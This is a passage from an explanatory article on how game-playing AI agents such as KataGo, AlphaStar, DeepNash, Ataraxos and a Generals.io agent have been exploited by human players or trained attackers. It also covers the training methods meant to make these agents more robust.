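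KataGo has since adopted transformers too. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. That might include some fights over rings, but the earlier transformer had the weakness too, so the design alone doesn't remove it. Wu's network was also trained far more than the one Tseng and colleagues built. Researchers would have to train a new attacker against it to find out whether it is safer, and nobody seems to have published a result of that kind yet.

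### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, with a system designed to expose the agent's weaknesses. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and see only the areas near their own units and buildings. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each.

MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live rematch in January 2019. He flew a few soldiers to the edge of its base in a transport ship and attacked. AlphaStar brought its whole army home to defend. MaNa loaded the soldiers back into the ship and left, then returned when AlphaStar's army set off again. AlphaStar could have left a small force at home, but it kept marching its whole army back and forth while MaNa built an army strong enough to win.

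This resembles the split-pushing that beat OpenAI Five. But it was only one game, and MaNa's opponent was a different version from the ones he had lost to. DeepMind had trained this version for just a week, and it had to move a camera as a human does, whereas the earlier versions could see everything within their units' view at once.

*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes DeepMind's final training system, a league of agents with different jobs. The main agents tried to beat every agent in the league. Main exploiters played only against the main agents and tried to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. DeepMind regularly reset them to a network trained to imitate human games, so they would look for new weaknesses instead of exploiting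 the same one again.

The main agents played their current selves in 35 per cent of games, and mostly played saved versions of the other agents in the rest. They met difficult opponents more often. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability w, the system gave that opponent a weight of

(1 − w)²

An opponent that the agent beats half the time therefore gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90 per cent of the time gets 0.01, so the agent plays the first opponent 25 times as often as the second.

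OpenAI Five also played difficult past versions of itself more often, but each of those had once been the main agent and had trained to win in general. AlphaStar's exploiters, which OpenAI Five lacked, could spend their whole training on one odd strategy as long as it beat the current main agent. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar also started from human games, which gave it examples of strategies that self-play might not have found.

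The final AlphaStar reached the top league with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the public ladder. It lost about a third of its last 90 games there, and perhaps some of those losses were to strategies it handled badly. But it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents usually didn't know they were playing an AI and could hardly work together on an exploit the way players did in the Arena.

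No public test comparable to Pelrine's games shows whether people could have beaten the final AlphaStar repeatedly. Wang and colleagues list its training league among the methods that may be more robust than ordinary self-play, though they require more computation. Greater robustness is plausible, but the ladder results can't confirm it.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Some developers have tried to design training methods that produce agents with low exploitability. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepMind's approach for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Its agent, DeepNash, is trained to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

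Ordinary self-play can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. DeepNash's training dampens the cycle by adjusting the reward. An action becomes less rewarding if the agent chooses it more often than a fixed reference policy does, and more rewarding if it chooses it less often:

adjusted reward = r − η × ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, π_ref(a) is the probability that the reference policy chooses it, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The opponent's choices cause an opposite adjustment, which keeps the game zero-sum. Suppose the reference policy plays rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time, while the agent plays rock 60 per cent of the time and scissors 20 per cent. With η at 0.2, the reward for rock falls by 0.12 and the reward for scissors rises by 0.10, so the agent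 has an incentive to become less predictable.

Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In theory these steps lead to an equilibrium, but DeepNash uses a neural network and can only approximate them. It won 84 per cent of 50 games against strong human players on an online Stratego site, which put it among the site's top three players of all time. Nobody can compute how exploitable DeepNash was, because full Stratego is too large.

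Ataraxos, the Stratego agent that Sokota and colleagues developed in 2025, is stronger still. It won the long match against Pim Niemeijer, and a version for Barrage Stratego, which uses fewer pieces, beat three players who had each won several world championships. The researchers used the same methods to build strong agents for the card game dou dizhu and the cooperative game Hanabi. Ataraxos's computing cost was far lower than that of earlier Stratego agents, so other researchers could more easily afford to train such an agent and then an attacker against it.

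Niemeijer's match was a much harder test than most teams gave OpenAI Five. But he searched for weaknesses alone, without a machine-trained attacker whose games he could learn from, and KataGo might well have passed the same test in 2021.

Nobody exploited the agent for Generals.io, another game with fog of war. Straka and colleagues trained it for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It won its long match against the best player and beat the second-best by 32 games to 18. The second-best player's 36 per cent win rate is respectable against a superhuman agent but does not suggest a reliable exploit. Nobody has reported training an attacker against this agent either.

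### Later agents in team battle games

OpenAI Five's closest successor played *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game with the same basic design as Dota 2. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this Tencent agent, which could play 40 heroes, more than twice as many as OpenAI Five. The agent beat professional players and won about 98 per cent of its games in a large public test.

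As with OpenAI Five's 99.4 per cent, a few teams could have learned to win every time without changing this average much. This test was restricted too, since the agent's pool left out many of the game's heroes.

Since 2019, there has been no well-known case of an agent playing professionals at Dota 2 or League of Legends with every hero and mechanic available. It therefore remains untested whether an agent trained on the full game would handle split-pushing any better. OpenAI's experiments with larger hero pools gave mixed results, and a company that tried would also have to pay for long training runs each time the game changed.

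### Comparing the cases

| Agent | Attackers' access | Could people repeat a win? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's one-on-one bot | Public games | Yes, with several tricks | Worked for the magic wand; not reported for the three later tricks |
| OpenAI Five | Four days of public games against a fixed copy | One team won ten in a row | None reported |
| KataGo | Unlimited games and use of its network | Yes; Pelrine won 14 of 15 against a KataGo bot | Stopped old attacks but not new ones |
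| AlphaStar | Live matches and anonymous ladder games | Unknown | Exploiters during training; no public test of their success |
| Ataraxos | 20 games against one expert | No reliable method found | Not needed so far |
| Generals.io agent | Two months of ladder games and two long matches | No reliable method found | Not needed so far |

Attackers had far better access to KataGo than to the other agents, and its weakness is the best documented, so it is risky to read the table as a ranking of robustness. Ataraxos may be harder to exploit because of how it learned, or its attackers may have had too few chances to find a weakness. Researchers could test this by giving an attacker the same access to Ataraxos's network that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo's.

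People's results depend less on access. Visitors beat the one-on-one bot after watching others do it, and Pelrine beat KataGo after studying games that a machine had won. In both cases, finding the strategy was harder than carrying it out. The strategy that beat OpenAI Five probably took more skill to carry out, since five people had to coordinate it for a whole game.

The repairs that look most successful haven't been tested properly. After OpenAI added the magic wand to the one-on-one bot's training, the bot stopped losing to opponents who used it. After KataGo's first repair, the original attacker also soon stopped winning, but the repair failed once Wang and colleagues trained the attacker again.
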